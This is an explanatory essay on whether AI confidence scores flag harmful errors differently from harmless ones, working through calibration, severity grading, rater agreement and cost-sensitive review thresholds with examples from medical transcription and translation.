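# Whether confidence scores can flag harmful errors differently from harmless ones

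## What a confidence score says and how harm is graded

A confidence score is a number that an AI system attaches to its output, or to a single word of it, to estimate how likely that output is to be correct. Programs that transcribe speech, translate text, write captions and answer questions can all produce one, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. People use the scores to decide what to check. An editor might underline every transcribed word below 0.7, and a hospital might send every answer below 0.9 to a doctor. Some of the errors that go unchecked are much more harmful than others, but an estimate of the chance of an error need not indicate how harmful it would be.

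Suppose a speech recogniser transcribes two sentences from a medical consultation and gives each a confidence score of 0.93. The doctor first said "um, take the tablets with food every morning and evening", and the transcript omits the "um". The doctor then said "take fifty milligrams of the medicine every morning and evening", and the transcript has "fifteen" instead of "fifty". The missing "um" is harmless, but a patient who followed the second transcript would take less than a third of the dose. An editor who checks only sentences scoring below 0.9 would review neither. Word error rate, the standard measure of transcription quality, is also the same for both sentences. It is the number of substituted, inserted and deleted words divided by the number of words spoken, which is one in ten in each case.

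A single pair like this doesn't show how scores behave in general. Across thousands of sentences, scores might still be lower on wrong doses than on missing filler words, perhaps because numbers are easy to mishear. Testing this requires a way to grade harm and a comparison between harmful and harmless errors, and studies often omit that comparison.

### Where the scores come from

A system that generates text builds it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The simplest confidence score is the probability of the token it picked. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) write that this score is common for current speech recognisers but often unreliable, because the recognisers are overconfident.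 To score a whole sentence, developers can average the logarithms of its token probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that without averaging, a long sentence would look more doubtful than a short one merely because of its length.

Token probabilities cannot flag a deleted word, because a word missing from the output has no probability. When Kuhn and colleagues compared the output of nine recognisers with correct transcripts, 7,489 of the 394,348 word pairs were deletions, which they had to leave out of their analysis. If a recogniser drops the "not" from "do not drive", no word remains for an editor to underline. Even when a word has a score, the score mixes doubt about phrasing with doubt about content, because many wordings share a meaning. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) makes this point about language models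 in general. A translation system that splits probability between "doctor" and "physician" may give each a fairly low score, and the editor then sees a flag on a harmless word.

One attempt to get round this is repeated sampling, in which the user runs the model several times on the same input and measures how much the answers disagree. In semantic entropy, a version described in the same survey, a second model groups answers that mean the same thing, matching two answers only if each implies the other. The score is the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If nine answers out of ten amount to "50 mg" and one to "15 mg", H is about 0.33 (with natural logarithms). An even split gives 0.69. If all ten agree, H is 0, which counts as full confidence, even if the dose they agree on is wrong.

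A developer can also train a separate network to produce the score. In speech recognition, this estimator uses signals from inside the recogniser to predict whether each word is right. In translation, quality estimation systems predict how good a translation is without comparing it with a human reference. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, point out that these systems learn mainly from general quality ratings or from the amount of editing a translation needed. An estimator can learn to predict how severe an error is if its training labels record severity, which right-or-wrong labels do not.

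Finally, a language model can state its confidence. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes numeric statements ("I am 85% sure") from verbal hedges, from which a researcher has to infer a confidence level. For models tuned on human feedback, a stated number can match how often the model is right better than token probabilities do, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, though prompting alone does not reliably fix overconfidence. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 methods on medical consultations, ten based on token probabilities, thirteen on consistency between answers and four on stated confidence. A result for one method may not hold for the others.

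### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores can be judged on calibration and discrimination, and a score can be good by one measure and useless by the other. Calibration is how closely scores match how often outputs are correct. For example, 90% of outputs with a score of 0.9 should be correct. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct outputs above wrong ones.

Suppose two systems score the same ten transcribed sentences, of which eight are correct and two are wrong. System A gives all ten a score of 0.8. It is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the sentences are correct, but its scores don't help find the two errors. System B gives the correct sentences 0.65 and the wrong ones 0.55. These scores are far from the true frequencies of 100% and 0%, but an editor who checks every sentence scored below 0.6 finds both errors without checking any correct ones.

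Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, use the standard measure of each property. Expected calibration error sorts outputs into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin. System A gets 0. System B gets 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.39. For discrimination the measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one:

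AUROC = P(score of a correct output > score of a wrong output), with ties counting one half.

System A gives every sentence the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. System B ranks the correct sentence above the wrong one in all 16 pairs, so its AUROC is 1. Real scores fall in between. Liu and colleagues asked models to judge whether texts contained hallucinations (fluent content with no basis in fact or source). The five low-cost judges they tested had average AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.73.

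Neither formula accounts for how much harm an error does. If one of System B's two wrong sentences scored 0.95 and the other stayed at 0.55, AUROC would drop to 0.5, because the 0.95 would outrank all eight correct sentences. If one error were the lost "um" and the other the wrong dose, calibration error and AUROC would be the same whichever error scored 0.95. A developer who tunes a system on these measures therefore has no reason to make sure the wrong dose gets the lower score.

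### How people grade the harm of an error

Severity grades usually come from human raters. In speech recognition, they are a fairly recent addition to word error rate. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) describes a 2024 scheme by Harrington that sorts substituted words into "minor" and "potentially major". Translation research has graded severity for longer. Its dominant scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), developed in two European research projects between 2012 and 2018.

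*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) sets out the best-known version. Professional translators highlight up to five errors in each passage and give each error a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader because it significantly changes the meaning or appears in a visible or important place. A minor error is noticeable but loses no meaning. Major errors count 5 and minor errors count 1, except that minor punctuation errors count 0.1 and a passage too garbled to separate its errors counts 25. "Neutral" remarks, which record the rater's taste, count 0. The passage's score is the sum of these weights, averaged over raters.

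The MQM standard also has a "critical" grade and recommends weights of 0, 1, 10 and 100 for none, minor, major and critical. Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical grade. They argued that what makes an error critical often depends on how the text is used, and they expected raters of general translation to draw the line between major and critical very subjectively. That was a sensible choice for ranking systems that translate news, but it means that "fifteen" for "fifty" milligrams gets the same 5 points as a mistranslation that turns a footballer's left foot into his right. They chose the 5 by trying weights from 1 to 10 and keeping the one that best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart, not by estimating consequences. A study that treats MQM "major" as "harmful" is therefore testing mostly for changed meaning, whether or not the change is dangerous.

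Medical scales grade errors by their consequences. Mehandru and colleagues had three bilingual physicians grade Chinese machine translations of 28 sentences from emergency-department discharge instructions. The physicians graded separately on a five-step scale, then met to settle their disagreements. They rated 11 translations clinically insignificant, 8 mildly significant, 6 moderately significant, 2 highly significant and 1, of an instruction about seizure medicines, life-threatening. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses a similar World Health Organization scale, which runs from no harm through mild, moderate and severe harm to death.

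Studies differ in the question they ask raters. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, showed clinicians a correct transcript beside a faulty one and asked whether the error, if left uncorrected, "would have changed" their understanding of the patient's condition. The clinicians could answer no change, a change with minimal clinical impact, or a change with significant impact. One example error changed "there is some extra bleeding" to "there isn't some extra bleeding". Other studies ask what would happen if a clinician acted on a wrong answer. In all of these studies, raters judge potential harm without observing a patient.

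### How far the raters agree

Raw agreement between raters can mislead, since two people who hand out grades at random will sometimes coincide. Kappa corrects for this. With P as the observed agreement and Pₑ as the agreement that chance alone would produce given how often each grade occurs,

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between raters, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa is used for two raters and Fleiss' kappa for three or more.

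In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering* (2026), Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues asked two radiologists and a senior radiology resident to grade all 572 wrong options in a set of 169 multiple-choice questions. A high grade meant that choosing the option as the final diagnosis could plausibly lead to substantial harm. A moderate grade meant delay or poorer treatment with limited or reversible effects, and a low grade meant that the choice was unlikely to matter. Observed agreement between the graders was 0.46 and chance agreement was 0.34, so κ = 0.12 / 0.66 = 0.18. An earlier preprint of the same study, *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), reported a κ of 0.02. The study was mainly about agreement between models, and Farajiamiri and colleagues call the severity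 results exploratory.

Other raters have agreed more closely. In *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), two physicians graded 100 chatbot responses from 0 to 4 for the harm of leaving out information a patient needed. Their weighted kappa was 0.58. Weighted kappa penalises small disagreements less than large ones, so this is not directly comparable with the radiologists' 0.18. The two clinicians in the study by Ellis and colleagues agreed on 79% of 298 transcript pairs, with a kappa of 0.54, and most of their disagreements were over whether an impact was minimal or absent.

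Raters seem to agree more easily on correctness than on matters of degree. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether answers were correct, with a mean kappa of about 0.61. On a related measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, they reached 0.60 for correctness but only 0.21 for question difficulty. Difficulty is different from severity, but raters have to grade both without an answer key.

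Kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree, which matters here because serious errors are often rare. When nearly every item gets the same grade, the agreement expected by chance is already close to 1, so a handful of disagreements can bring kappa down to about zero. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of raters gave identical scores 97% of the time on one item and still had a kappa of −0.01. This effect doesn't explain the low kappa for the radiology grades, which were well spread (25% low, 52% moderate and 23% high) and had poor raw agreement too.

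Translation raters differ even on how many errors there are to grade. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) compared several groups of annotators on the same English-to-German translations. One group using their protocol marked 0.45 errors per passage and another marked 1.00. Under MQM, their annotators marked 0.53, while those in an earlier evaluation campaign had marked 3.37. The proportion of major errors stayed between 32% and 37% throughout. So annotators can produce similar proportions of major errors while marking quite different sets of errors.

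Noisy grades hide a real link between confidence and severity, especially when harmful errors are rare. Suppose a collection has 100 harmful and 900 harmless errors, and a confidence threshold flags 60% of the harmful ones and 30% of the harmless ones. If raters put one error in ten, chosen at random, into the wrong group, the group labeled harmful contains 90 harmful errors and 90 harmless ones. The threshold flags 81 of those 180, or 45%, and 249 of the 820 labeled harmless, or 30%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 15. If raters misplace three errors in ten, the shares become 36% and 31%, a difference that a study of a few hundred errors could easily miss.

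Random grading mistakes like these shrink a difference but do not, on average, reverse it. A null result based on grades as unreliable as the radiology ones is therefore very weak evidence that confidence and severity are unrelated. Systematic mistakes are worse because they can create a link where none exists. For example, raters who see the system's score may grade its confident errors as less harmful. Farajiamiri and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by hiding the models' answers from the people grading the options.

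### Harmful against harmless

With a score and a grade for each error, the comparison itself is simple. Choose a threshold t, flag every output whose score c falls below it, and work out two shares:

P(c < t | harmful error) and P(c < t | harmless error).

If the score flags a larger share of harmful errors than of harmless ones, it carries some information about severity, whatever the reason. If the shares are equal, the flags detect errors but don't distinguish them by harm. If the share is smaller for harmful errors, a reader who relies on the flags will miss proportionally more of them. Testing the score requires the same threshold for both groups. Whether users should require more confidence where mistakes do more harm is a separate decision about consequences. The study also has to state the grade at which an error counts as harmful and include enough errors at or above it. Nine of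 the 28 discharge sentences are graded moderate or worse, so a single sentence changes the share of harmful errors flagged by 11 percentage points.

Reports often give the share of harmful errors that were confident but not the share of harmless ones. If a report says only that "most of the harmful errors were confident", readers can't tell whether harmless errors were any less so. The invented figures below illustrate this. In each case, a system makes 100 harmful and 400 harmless errors, and 70% of the harmful errors score at or above the threshold of 0.9.

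| Case | Harmful errors at 0.9 or above | Harmless errors at 0.9 or above | Share below 0.9: harmful | Share below 0.9: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 of 100 | 360 of 400 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 70 of 100 | 280 of 400 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 70 of 100 | 160 of 400 | 30% | 60% |

The headline figure of 70% is the same in all three cases. The score flags harmful errors three times as often as harmless ones in case 1, equally often in case 2, and half as often in case 3. A hospital can learn from the 70% that the threshold misses most of the dangerous errors, but not whether it misses them at a different rate from harmless ones.

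For errors in general, too, the share made with high confidence can mislead on its own. In the hallucination tests by Liu and colleagues, the language model gpt-6-sol gave a confidence of 0.9 or more to 69% of its wrong verdicts, compared with 88% of all its verdicts. Its confident verdicts were therefore wrong less often than its others, so the score carried some information about correctness.

Published measures of dangerous confidence can have this gap. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) counts a response as "dangerous overconfidence" when it is wrong, is either high-risk or unsafe, and has a confidence of at least 0.80. It then divides the count by the number of cases the model answered. This rate rises if a model makes more errors, if more of its errors are risky, or if it is more confident in general. Without a matching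 rate for low-risk errors, readers can't tell whether confidence differs between high-risk and low-risk errors.

*ELICITED* (2026), a test of medical triage by chatbot, comes closer. It compares each model's confidence on severe under-triage, where the model rates a patient as much less urgent than they are, with its confidence on correct answers. For most models with enough severe cases, confidence was similar or higher on the severe errors, so a low score would not single them out. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident on severe errors than on correct answers, but any score that helps separate right answers from wrong ones would tend to be lower on errors, mild or severe. To tell whether these two models' scores reflect severity, we would also need to know how much their confidence falls when they under-triage a patient only slightly.

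## Why the probability of an error and its cost are separate quantities

An editor deciding what to check needs to know both how likely an error is and how much harm it would do, whether or not a confidence score carries information about harm. With both numbers, the editor can decide by simple arithmetic.

### A threshold for each cost

Suppose a transcribed word has a confidence score s, an undetected error in it would cost C, and a review costs r. Assume for now that the score is calibrated, that a correct word costs nothing, and that a reviewer always catches and fixes an error. If the editor accepts the word, the expected cost is (1 − s)C, the chance of an error times its cost. A review costs r whether or not the word is wrong. Reviewing is therefore cheaper when

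(1 − s)C > r, or equivalently s < 1 − r/C.

The threshold 1 − r/C rises towards 1 as errors get more costly. When an error costs no more than a review, the threshold is 0 or lower, and there is no reason to check anything.

Now take a filler word and a drug dose, with a review cost of 0.5 for each.

| Word | Score | Cost of an error | Expected cost if accepted | Threshold 1 − r/C | Cheaper choice | Choice at a single threshold of 0.9 |
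|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler word | 0.80 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Accept | Review |
| Drug dose | 0.97 | 100 | 3 | 0.995 | Review | Accept |

The single threshold of 0.9 leads to the wrong decision on both the filler word and the dose. The editor reviews the filler word at a cost of 0.5 and accepts the dose at an expected cost of 3, for a total of 3.5. Accepting the filler word and reviewing the dose would cost 0.7. No single threshold can achieve that, because any threshold high enough to flag the dose also flags the filler word, and reviewing both costs 1.

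A fixed threshold t is right only for errors that cost r/(1 − t), where r is the cost of a review. For t = 0.9, that is ten times the cost of a review, or 5 in this example. An editor who picks 0.9 because it is a round number is implicitly assuming that every error costs 5, which is far too high for the filler word and far too low for the dose.

The rule needs only the ratio of the cost of a wrong dose to the cost of a review. As Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, multiplying every cost by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to all of them, leaves the best decisions unchanged. The editor therefore only has to decide how many reviews would be worth doing to prevent one wrong dose, which is 200 in the table.

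Reviewers miss some errors. If they catch a share d of them, a review prevents an expected loss of d(1 − s)C, and the threshold becomes 1 − r/(dC). With d = 0.8, the threshold for the dose barely moves, from 0.995 to 0.994, while the threshold for the filler word drops from 0.5 to 0.375. Imperfect review is therefore a reason to check less often for minor errors, but it hardly affects the case for checking for serious ones.

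### Chow's rule

Researchers in pattern recognition call this rule Chow's rule when all errors have the same cost. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best way for a recognition system to reject some inputs instead of classifying them. In the modern form given by Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, a correct answer costs 0, every wrong answer costs 1, and a rejection costs c, which is less than 0.5. The system should reject an input when its highest class probability is 1 − c or less.

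This is the editor's threshold with c = r/C. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives a slightly more general version in which correct answers can also have a cost. The ratio is then (w_r − w_c)/(w_e − w_c), where w_r is the cost of rejecting an item, w_c is the cost of classifying it correctly and w_e is the cost of getting it wrong.

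When c is the same for every input, Chow's rule uses a single threshold, which causes the problems described above. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states a version in which the rejection cost depends on the input x, so the threshold is 1 − c(x). Rejection costs of 0.5 for the filler word and 0.005 for the dose give the two thresholds in the table.

In Elkan's credit card example, the stakes depend on the size of the payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20, because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. On these figures, the bank should approve a $100 payment if it is at least about 85% sure the payment is legitimate, but for a $1,000 payment it has to be about 96% sure. If it is 90%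 sure that each is legitimate, it should approve the small payment and refuse the large one.

When the costs of errors are unknown, Guan and colleagues propose a separate cap for each class on the share of cases a system may reject. The user still has to make a judgement about cost when deciding which class gets the higher cap. Tests of abstention are needed to determine whether any of these schemes reduces harm in practice. The same is true of conformal risk control, which uses labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps average loss under a chosen limit.

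### Expected harm

So far each word has had a single error cost, but the damage from a wrong word depends on what the speaker really said. Let p(y) be the probability that y is the truth, given the audio, and let L(a, y) be the cost of output a when the truth is y. The expected harm of the output is the sum over all possible truths:

H(a) = Σ p(y) L(a, y).

Suppose a recogniser transcribes "fifty milligrams" in two recordings, each time with a probability of 0.90. In the first, the remaining 0.10 goes to "fifteen milligrams", and an error would have a cost of 100. In the second, the speaker swallowed the end of the word, so the remaining 0.10 goes to "fifty milligram", and an error would have a cost of 1. The expected cost of an error is therefore 10 in the first recording and 0.1 in the second. If a review has a cost of 0.5, the editor should check only the first recording, even though the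 two outputs and their scores are identical.

Expected harm always splits into two factors,

H = (1 − s) × K,

where K is the average cost of an error in this output, supposing that there is one. In the two recordings K is 100 and 1. A confidence score supplies only s. A recogniser's own probabilities contain more than that, since they cover the alternatives as well, but an interface that shows only the top probability throws that information away.

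The alternatives could in principle also help with deleted words, which have no score of their own. If a recogniser outputs "do drive" but assigns some probability to "do not drive", the sum for the whole sentence includes the harm from the missing "not". This works only if the longer sentence is among the recogniser's alternatives and has a realistic probability.

The harm an error would do can also change which output is best, even when nobody reviews the output. Suppose a triage chatbot estimates a 10% chance of an emergency, and that telling an emergency patient to wait does 100 units of harm while sending someone to hospital needlessly does 5. The expected harm is 10 for the advice to wait and 4.5 for the advice to go to hospital. Going to hospital is therefore the better advice, but it has only a 10% chance of being correct, so a threshold on that probability would flag it. Transcripts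 are different because readers expect the words that the speaker most probably said, so the harm of an error should affect what gets checked but not what the recogniser writes.

The general rule is to review an output when its expected harm, H, exceeds the cost of a review, r. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, start from this rule and then address a practical objection, which is that r may be hard to set because injuries and staff time are measured in different units. A clinic could avoid setting r by capping the average harm of the outputs it accepts and reviewing as few as possible. It could also fix the share of outputs it has time to review and minimise the average harm of the rest. Franc and colleagues prove that the best strategy in all of these cases is to rank outputs by expected harm and review everything above a cut-off, choosing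 at random, if necessary, among outputs exactly at the cut-off. A clinic with a fixed number of reviewers therefore needs the ranking by harm just as much as one that has set r.

### When confidence alone is enough

A score can flag harmful errors without measuring harm, because only the ranking matters. Franc and colleagues call an uncertainty score "proper" if it puts inputs in the same order as their expected loss. The chance of an error, 1 − s, is proper if every error is equally harmful, since the expected harm H is then a constant times 1 − s. It is also proper if some errors are more harmful than others but expected harm always falls as confidence rises. This would hold for a recogniser that gave every drug dose a lower score than every filler word.

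Otherwise the ranking can fail, and it is easy to see when. Suppose output 1 has the higher confidence of two outputs. Ranking by confidence puts them in the wrong order if

K₁ / K₂ > (1 − s₂) / (1 − s₁).

For the dose at 0.97 and the filler word at 0.80, the right-hand side is 0.20 / 0.03, or about 6.7. So the dose should be checked first if a wrong dose is more than about 6.7 times as costly as a wrong filler word. If it is 100 times as costly, the filler word should be checked first only if the dose's score is above 0.998.

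Putting outputs in the right order for review is harder than flagging a larger share of harmful errors than of harmless ones. A score that meets the easier goal can still place many trivial outputs ahead of dangerous ones.

### Calibration judged by decisions

Calibration lets people with different costs use the same score. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day costs 0.1, and being without it on a wet day costs 0.9. If the person knows the true probability of rain, the best policy is to take the umbrella whenever that probability is at least 10%. If the forecast is only calibrated, applying the same threshold to it is still the best policy for someone who has no other information. Someone planning a garden party, whose costs are different, can apply a different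 threshold to the same forecast.

A calibrated confidence score is enough to decide whether to check a word when all errors have the same cost, but it can mislead when their costs differ. Suppose a recogniser writes "fifty milligrams" and gives a probability of 0.90 to "fifty", 0.08 to a harmless variant and 0.02 to "fifteen". Over many such cases, "fifty" is right 90% of the time, so the confidence score is calibrated, but the correct answer is the harmless variant in 2% of cases and "fifteen" in 8%. If the harmless error costs 1 and the "fifteen" error costs 100, the predicted cost of accepting the output is 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.08, while the actual average cost is 0.02 × 1 + 0.08 × 100 = 8.02. If calling a pharmacist to check costs 5, an editor who relies on the predicted cost will accept outputs that should have been checked.

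Cost-sensitive calibration is an attempt to rule out failures like this, by judging scores on the losses that follow when people act on them. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, define a version called decision calibration. Start with a set of loss functions ℓ, each giving the cost of every action for every possible truth. Predictions p̂ are decision-calibrated for that set if

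E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂))]

for every loss in the set and every decision rule δ that is optimal for some loss in the set. Here Y is the actual truth and Ŷ is an imaginary truth drawn from the predicted probabilities. The left-hand side is the average loss that a user would calculate from the predictions, and the right-hand side is the average loss the user would really suffer. In the "fifty" example they are 2.08 and 8.02 for an editor who accepts everything.

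Zhao and colleagues show that decision calibration gives a user two guarantees. First, choosing the action with the lowest predicted loss works at least as well, on average, as following a rule designed for any other loss in the set. Second, the user can calculate the average loss in advance, which is valuable when outcomes are learned late or never. Their example is a hospital that can't follow up all its patients.

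Zhao and colleagues also prove that a confidence score is calibrated if and only if the predictions are decision-calibrated for one narrow family of losses, in which a correct answer has a loss of 0, any wrong answer has a loss of 1, and "I don't know" has a fixed loss between 0 and 1. Ordinary calibration therefore covers only the family behind Chow's rule with equal costs, which they call "a tiny subset" of the decisions people care about. Covering every possible loss would require the whole set of predicted probabilities to match the true frequencies, and the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of possible answers. If users choose among a limited number of actions, such as accept, review and reject, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially, and they provide an algorithm for adjusting an existing model.

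The guarantees hold only on average, not for each individual patient. They also require the loss to depend only on the action and the truth, not on other features of the input. A cost table can rate "fifteen" for "fifty" as worse than "fifty milligram" for "fifty milligrams", but it can't rate the same mistake as worse when the drug is more toxic or the patient is a child, unless the system's predictions include the drug or the patient.

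*Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to losses that rise more steeply than the outcome, such as those of a health service that gives extra weight to severe outcomes. It describes each outcome with a list of m features, where m can be enormous or infinite. If users always take the action with the lowest predicted loss, the number of samples needed to check whether a model is decision-calibrated grows at least as fast as √m. The number stops depending on m if users respond smoothly, meaning that they usually pick the better action but are less consistent when two actions are nearly equal. Checking is hard for a fixed review threshold because the response changes abruptly at the threshold.

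Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, measure how much payoff people can lose by trusting miscalibrated scores. For a single decision task, they compare the average payoff from trusting the scores with the average payoff after each score is replaced by the true frequency at that score. Calibration Decision Loss is the largest difference between these two payoffs over all tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is zero only if the scores are perfectly calibrated. If it is 0.01, nobody with payoffs in that range loses more than 0.01 per decision, on average, by trusting the scores.

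This can differ a lot from expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between scores and frequencies. In Hu and Wu's example, half of the forecasts give a 40% chance of rain when the true frequency is 20%, and the other half give 60% when it is 80%. The calibration error is 0.2. But someone who takes an umbrella at 50% or more makes the same choice with the wrong forecasts as with the right ones, and loses nothing. Other users, with thresholds at 30% or 70%, would lose something. Taking the worst case over all tasks, Hu and Wu find that

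ECE² ≤ Calibration Decision Loss ≤ 2 × ECE.

For costly items, the danger is more often a small calibration error that changes the editor's decision. In the dose example, an error costs 100 and the editor reviews any dose scored below 0.995. If a group of doses scores 0.99 and only 96% are right, the calibration error is 0.03, but the editor reviews them all, so the miscalibration causes no loss. If another group scores 0.999 and 99% are right, the calibration error is only 0.009, but the editor accepts these doses at an expected cost of 1 each, when a review would have cost 0.5. Hu and Wu restrict payoffs to the range from 0 to 1 only to fix the scale, and the loss grows in proportion to the stakes. Where costs run up to 100, a Calibration Decision Loss of 0.01 allows an average loss of 1 per word, twice the cost of a review.

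### How a calibrated score can hide a costly tier

Both measures, like any average over all words, can miss low accuracy on one group of words. Suppose 80% of the words in a set of transcripts are ordinary and 95% of those are correct. The other 20% are doses, of which only 70% are correct. Overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. So a system that gives every word a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0 and a Calibration Decision Loss of 0.

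Suppose 1,000 words consist of 800 ordinary words and 200 doses, and the confidence score implies a 10% error rate for both. A hospital relying on the score would expect errors in 80 ordinary words and 20 doses, but the actual counts are 40 and 60. Both pairs total 100, so the score looks perfectly calibrated. But if an ordinary error costs 1 and a wrong dose costs 100, the expected cost is 2,080 and the actual cost is 6,040.

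The hospital may also make the wrong decision. If checking a dose means telephoning the prescriber, at a cost of 20, the hospital won't call, because the score implies an expected harm of only 10 per dose. The actual expected harm is 30 per dose, so accepting all 200 doses causes an expected harm of 6,000, while 200 calls would have cost 4,000. If a review cost 0.5, the hospital would check every dose whether the accuracy was 90% or 70%, and the bad calibration would do no damage. A hidden tier does the most harm when reviews are also expensive.

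Gopalan and Hu describe the same weakness in medical risk prediction, where a model can be calibrated for the population and wrong for a small group of patients with a particular history. The usual remedy is multicalibration, which requires scores to match frequencies within each of a chosen collection of groups. For transcripts, the groups could be cost tiers:

P(correct | score = v, tier = k) = v for every score v and tier k.

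In the example, ordinary words would get a score of 0.95 and doses a score of 0.70. These scores would fix the bill and the decision about telephoning, but they wouldn't show which 60 doses are wrong, because all 200 have the same score.

Tiers have to be assigned from the system's output, before anyone knows the correct text. If a recogniser turns "fifty milligrams" into "fifty minigrams", a word list may still put the phrase in the right tier. But if it drops the dose, or turns a drug's name into an everyday word, the error is placed in the tier for ordinary words, where the threshold is low. Calibration within tiers therefore does not protect against errors whose seriousness isn't visible in the output.

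Data are also scarce where precision matters most. The dose threshold of 0.995 corresponds to one error in 200. In a test of 1,000 doses with exactly that error rate, we would expect five errors, but anywhere from two to nine could easily occur by chance. The estimated error rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.9%, and the editor couldn't tell whether the doses met the threshold.

Separate thresholds can help even if all errors are equally harmful. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of satellite and other remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates are wrong, and proposes a different threshold for each class. In the hospital's transcripts, doses need a stricter threshold partly because mistakes in them can do serious harm and partly because their scores are inflated. Better calibration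 would correct the scores, but the potential harm would still justify a stricter threshold.

### Who should supply the costs

A developer could give users a single risk score that combines the probability of an error with its severity. Franc and colleagues show that this is technically feasible. One of their methods trains an uncertainty score directly on the losses from past predictions, so a developer with enough errors graded for severity could train a score that estimates expected harm. Or the developer could publish only the probability and let users weigh it by their own estimate of the harm.

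In the 1950s, philosophers of science debated whether scientists must weigh the consequences of being wrong. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that they must, because no hypothesis is ever completely verified, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept one. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which makes this a cost-dependent threshold. For example, Rudner argued that we would want far more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

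Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a judgement about how bad an error would be, and concluded that scientists should give probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. The evidence that the batch is safe might be good enough for giving it to pet monkeys but not to children, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will give either the veterinarian or the physician the wrong answer. Applying the strictest standard to every use doesn't help, because it is too strict for the less demanding ones. If the scientist reports the probability that the batch is safe, the physician and the veterinarian can each use it to make the right decision for their own patients.

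Jeffrey's argument applies to transcripts with very little change. Suppose a nurse and a billing clerk use the same transcript, in which a dose has a confidence score of 0.97, meaning a 3% chance of error. A wrong dose has a cost of 100 in the nurse's work and 1 in the clerk's, so the expected costs are 3 and 0.03. If the developer publishes only the risk of 3, the nurse can use it, but the clerk can't recover the probability of error from it, because a 30% chance of an error with a cost of 10 gives the same risk. A score with the cost built in would also include any flaws in the severity grades. A model trained on grades as inconsistent as those in the radiology study would learn a good deal of noise. If the hospital later changed its mind about severity, the developer would have to retrain the score.

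Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists should only state probabilities. He replied that stating that a probability is p means accepting the hypothesis that it is p, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He considered Rudner's reply among the strongest objections to his view. He also admitted that the view had serious difficulties, including that it needs a satisfactory theory of probability and doesn't resemble actual science, since textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a degree of confirmation. He allowed that these difficulties might defeat his own view, but he didn't think they could save Rudner's.

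Rudner's reply is weak as an argument about a single score, because a recogniser can compute 0.97 and print it without anybody accepting anything. But somebody must accept that the scores are calibrated well enough to release, and that decision has the structure Rudner described. The developer must choose how much test data is enough, which groups of words to test separately, and how large a gap to tolerate. A gap between 0.999 and 0.99 is negligible for filler words but serious for doses. A developer who tested only the overall calibration of the hospital's transcripts would have approved a score that was wrong on every dose.

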